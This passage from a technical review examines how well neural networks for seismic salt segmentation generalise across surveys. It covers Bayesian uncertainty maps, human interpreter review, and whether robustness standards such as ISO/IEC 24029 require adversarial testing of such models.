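| IoU for salt | 0.010 | 0.257 | 0.764 | 0.779 | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.861 | 0.921 | 0.971 |

The average score is 0.69, but seven surveys scored at least 0.76 and two failed. On survey 5, what the network labelled as salt barely overlapped with what the interpreter labelled as salt.

Warren and colleagues chose surveys with similar age, equipment and processing, so that differences in the salt itself would matter most. Both failures are at the eastern end of the study area, where carbonate rocks are more common. Sound travels through carbonates at about the same speed as through salt, so their boundaries produce similar echoes. Survey 5 also contains thin salt unlike any in the other surveys, and survey 1 has strong deep reflections that the other surveys lack. One slice of survey 1 has a sharp boundary at a depth of about 6 kilometres, yet the network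 missed the deeper salt, so high contrast does not seem to guarantee a good result.

Survey 8 was the only one recorded with cables on the seabed, yet it scored 0.811. This suggests that unfamiliar rock hurts performance more than unfamiliar equipment does, which counts slightly against the idea that new surveys resemble adversarial versions of old ones. But one survey is very little evidence, and survey 1's low score may be partly due to its amplitudes, which changed with depth in an unusual way.

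The scores in the table are somewhat too high. A pixel counts as salt if its predicted probability exceeds a threshold, and Warren and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest IoU on each test survey, which is impossible for a survey without labels. For a tenth survey they used a fairer method, averaging the predictions of all nine networks and applying the median of the earlier thresholds. This produced very few false detections in the shallow salt but missed some of the deeper structures that feed it.

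Warren and colleagues conclude that the model is close to generalising throughout the eastern Gulf. This seems too generous, since the model failed on two of the nine surveys there and they report no IoU for the tenth. They also did not show how much higher the scores would have been on random slices. The difference may be very large, since a U-Net trained on one real survey in the fault benchmark scored almost zero on another.

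### Uncertainty maps for the interpreter

A network's score for salt can be close to 1 even when the image looks nothing like its training data. Konuk and Shragge, in *Deep Learning for Probabilistic Salt Segmentation Using Bayesian Inference Machines*, therefore add two Bayesian layers at the end of a U-Net. An ordinary layer has fixed weights, while a Bayesian layer draws new ones each time it runs:

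w = μ + σ · ε

Training sets the mean μ and the spread σ of each weight, and ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Konuk and Shragge run the network 100 times on each image and give the interpreter two maps. The first shows salt probability, the share of runs in which a pixel scores above 0.5. The second shows uncertainty, the variance of the pixel's scores across the runs. These hypothetical pixels show how to read them:

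| Scores in 100 runs | Salt probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 every time | 100% | 0 |
| 0.9 in half the runs, 0.1 in the others | 50% | 0.16 |
| 0.55 every time | 100% | 0 |

The last pixel is almost a tie between salt and sediment, but it looks certain on both maps. An interpreter would also need to see the average score.

Konuk and Shragge trained the network on seismic images from a public TGS competition and tested it on BP 2004, a synthetic salt model. Uncertainty was high along the edges of the salt and where the network was wrong, which is what an interpreter needs. They show this only in pictures and do not measure how many of the errors had high uncertainty. They also do not check whether the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the pixels given a salt probability of 80% are salt. This would have been easy to check because the correct answer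 is known for a synthetic model.

The uncertainty map reflects only uncertainty in the weights of the last two layers. If the earlier layers represent carbonate and salt similarly, all 100 runs may give the same wrong answer.

### What an interpreter can catch

An interpreter compares the network's outline of the salt with the image and corrects it before the next migration. Interpreters can also use other types of data and their experience of the area, which the network does not have. The best check is a nearby well that passes through the salt, because its measurements show where the salt begins and ends. But a well tests the outline only along its own path, and there are no wells to check against when choosing where to drill the first one in an area.

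When the interpreter and the network disagree, either may be wrong. In survey 3, Warren and colleagues judged that the network had correctly found salt that was missing from the labels. They also report that label quality varied between surveys, partly because interpreters had limited time.

Review can fail if the interpreter sees a plausible outline first and accepts it, even where they would have drawn something different. None of these studies measures how often this happens. A company could measure it by having interpreters mark some slices before seeing the network's version, or by adding known errors to an outline and counting how many the interpreters catch.

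Shell's division of work may make such errors harder to catch. If specialists concentrate on the difficult 10% to 20% of the salt, they give less attention to places elsewhere where the network is confident but wrong. The team also recommends retraining the networks on data from completed projects, which could turn errors that interpreters have accepted into training labels.

In an emergency, there may be no time for a full review. Nava and colleagues' model mapped 7,090 landslides near Hualien in about three hours. At ten seconds per landslide, one person would need almost 20 hours to check them all. Reviewers could start with the landslides above roads and houses, but they would also have to search the unmarked slopes to find any the model missed.

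More review is not always safer. After an earthquake, an imperfect map available immediately may save more lives than a corrected one a day later, provided that rescue teams know nobody has checked it. *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, Operations Engineer's summary of guidance from the assurance company DNV, makes the same point about human oversight in general, noting that an AI component may do a task faster or better than a person.

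### Standards that could apply

The guidance is DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), a recommended practice for any industry. It describes how to set requirements for a particular system, collect evidence and show that the system complies. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a presentation by a DNV researcher, says the practice sets requirements for the assurance process. Operations Engineer lists robustness among the relevant properties of an AI component and says the effects of these properties only become clear in the whole system. For a salt model, this would mean checking how far an error in the outline moves the drilling target, which IoU does not measure. Neither description mentions adversarial testing, but a short summary could easily leave it out.

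The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals directly with the robustness of neural networks. In Part 2, a full standard, ISO (2023) covers formal proofs and acknowledges that they can be hard to scale up. Part 3 covers statistical tests and was still a draft in June 2026. The version that ISO (2025) circulated for comment would require developers to define the domain where the network will be used, set and justify thresholds before testing, and evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold. If TGS treated each survey as a separate part, an average IoU of 0.69 could not make up for a score of 0.010 on survey 5.

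The draft also allows a system to achieve robustness by handing control to a person. The developer can then test whether the system detects when a handover is needed. For salt mapping, a good test would show whether the contrast check or the uncertainty map flags surveys like 1 and 5, on which the network fails. None of the salt studies reports such a test.

The draft mentions adversarial testing but does not require it. It states that adversarial robustness "can be measured" with methods such as FGSM and PGD, but ISO standards use "can" for possibilities and "shall" for requirements. The draft also does not specify a perturbation budget or a number of steps, so a developer could run a single step and report a good score. Gu and colleagues' street-scene tests showed that a one-step score can be misleading.

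DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German specification for companies in all sectors, appears to go further. According to DIN, it sets quality requirements for robustness to both adversarial perturbations and natural noise, though it is not specific to geology. A search for guidance that applies to salt and fault models found no rule that specifically requires adversarial tests of them. Such a rule may still exist, and companies may have unpublished internal ones.

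A company could add an adversarial test to a whole-survey holdout with little extra work, since it already has the network and the labelled surveys, and usually has months before it drills. It could run PGD on the test survey and report how many metres the predicted base of the salt moves. Drilling engineers could then compare that distance with the margin they allow for the well.
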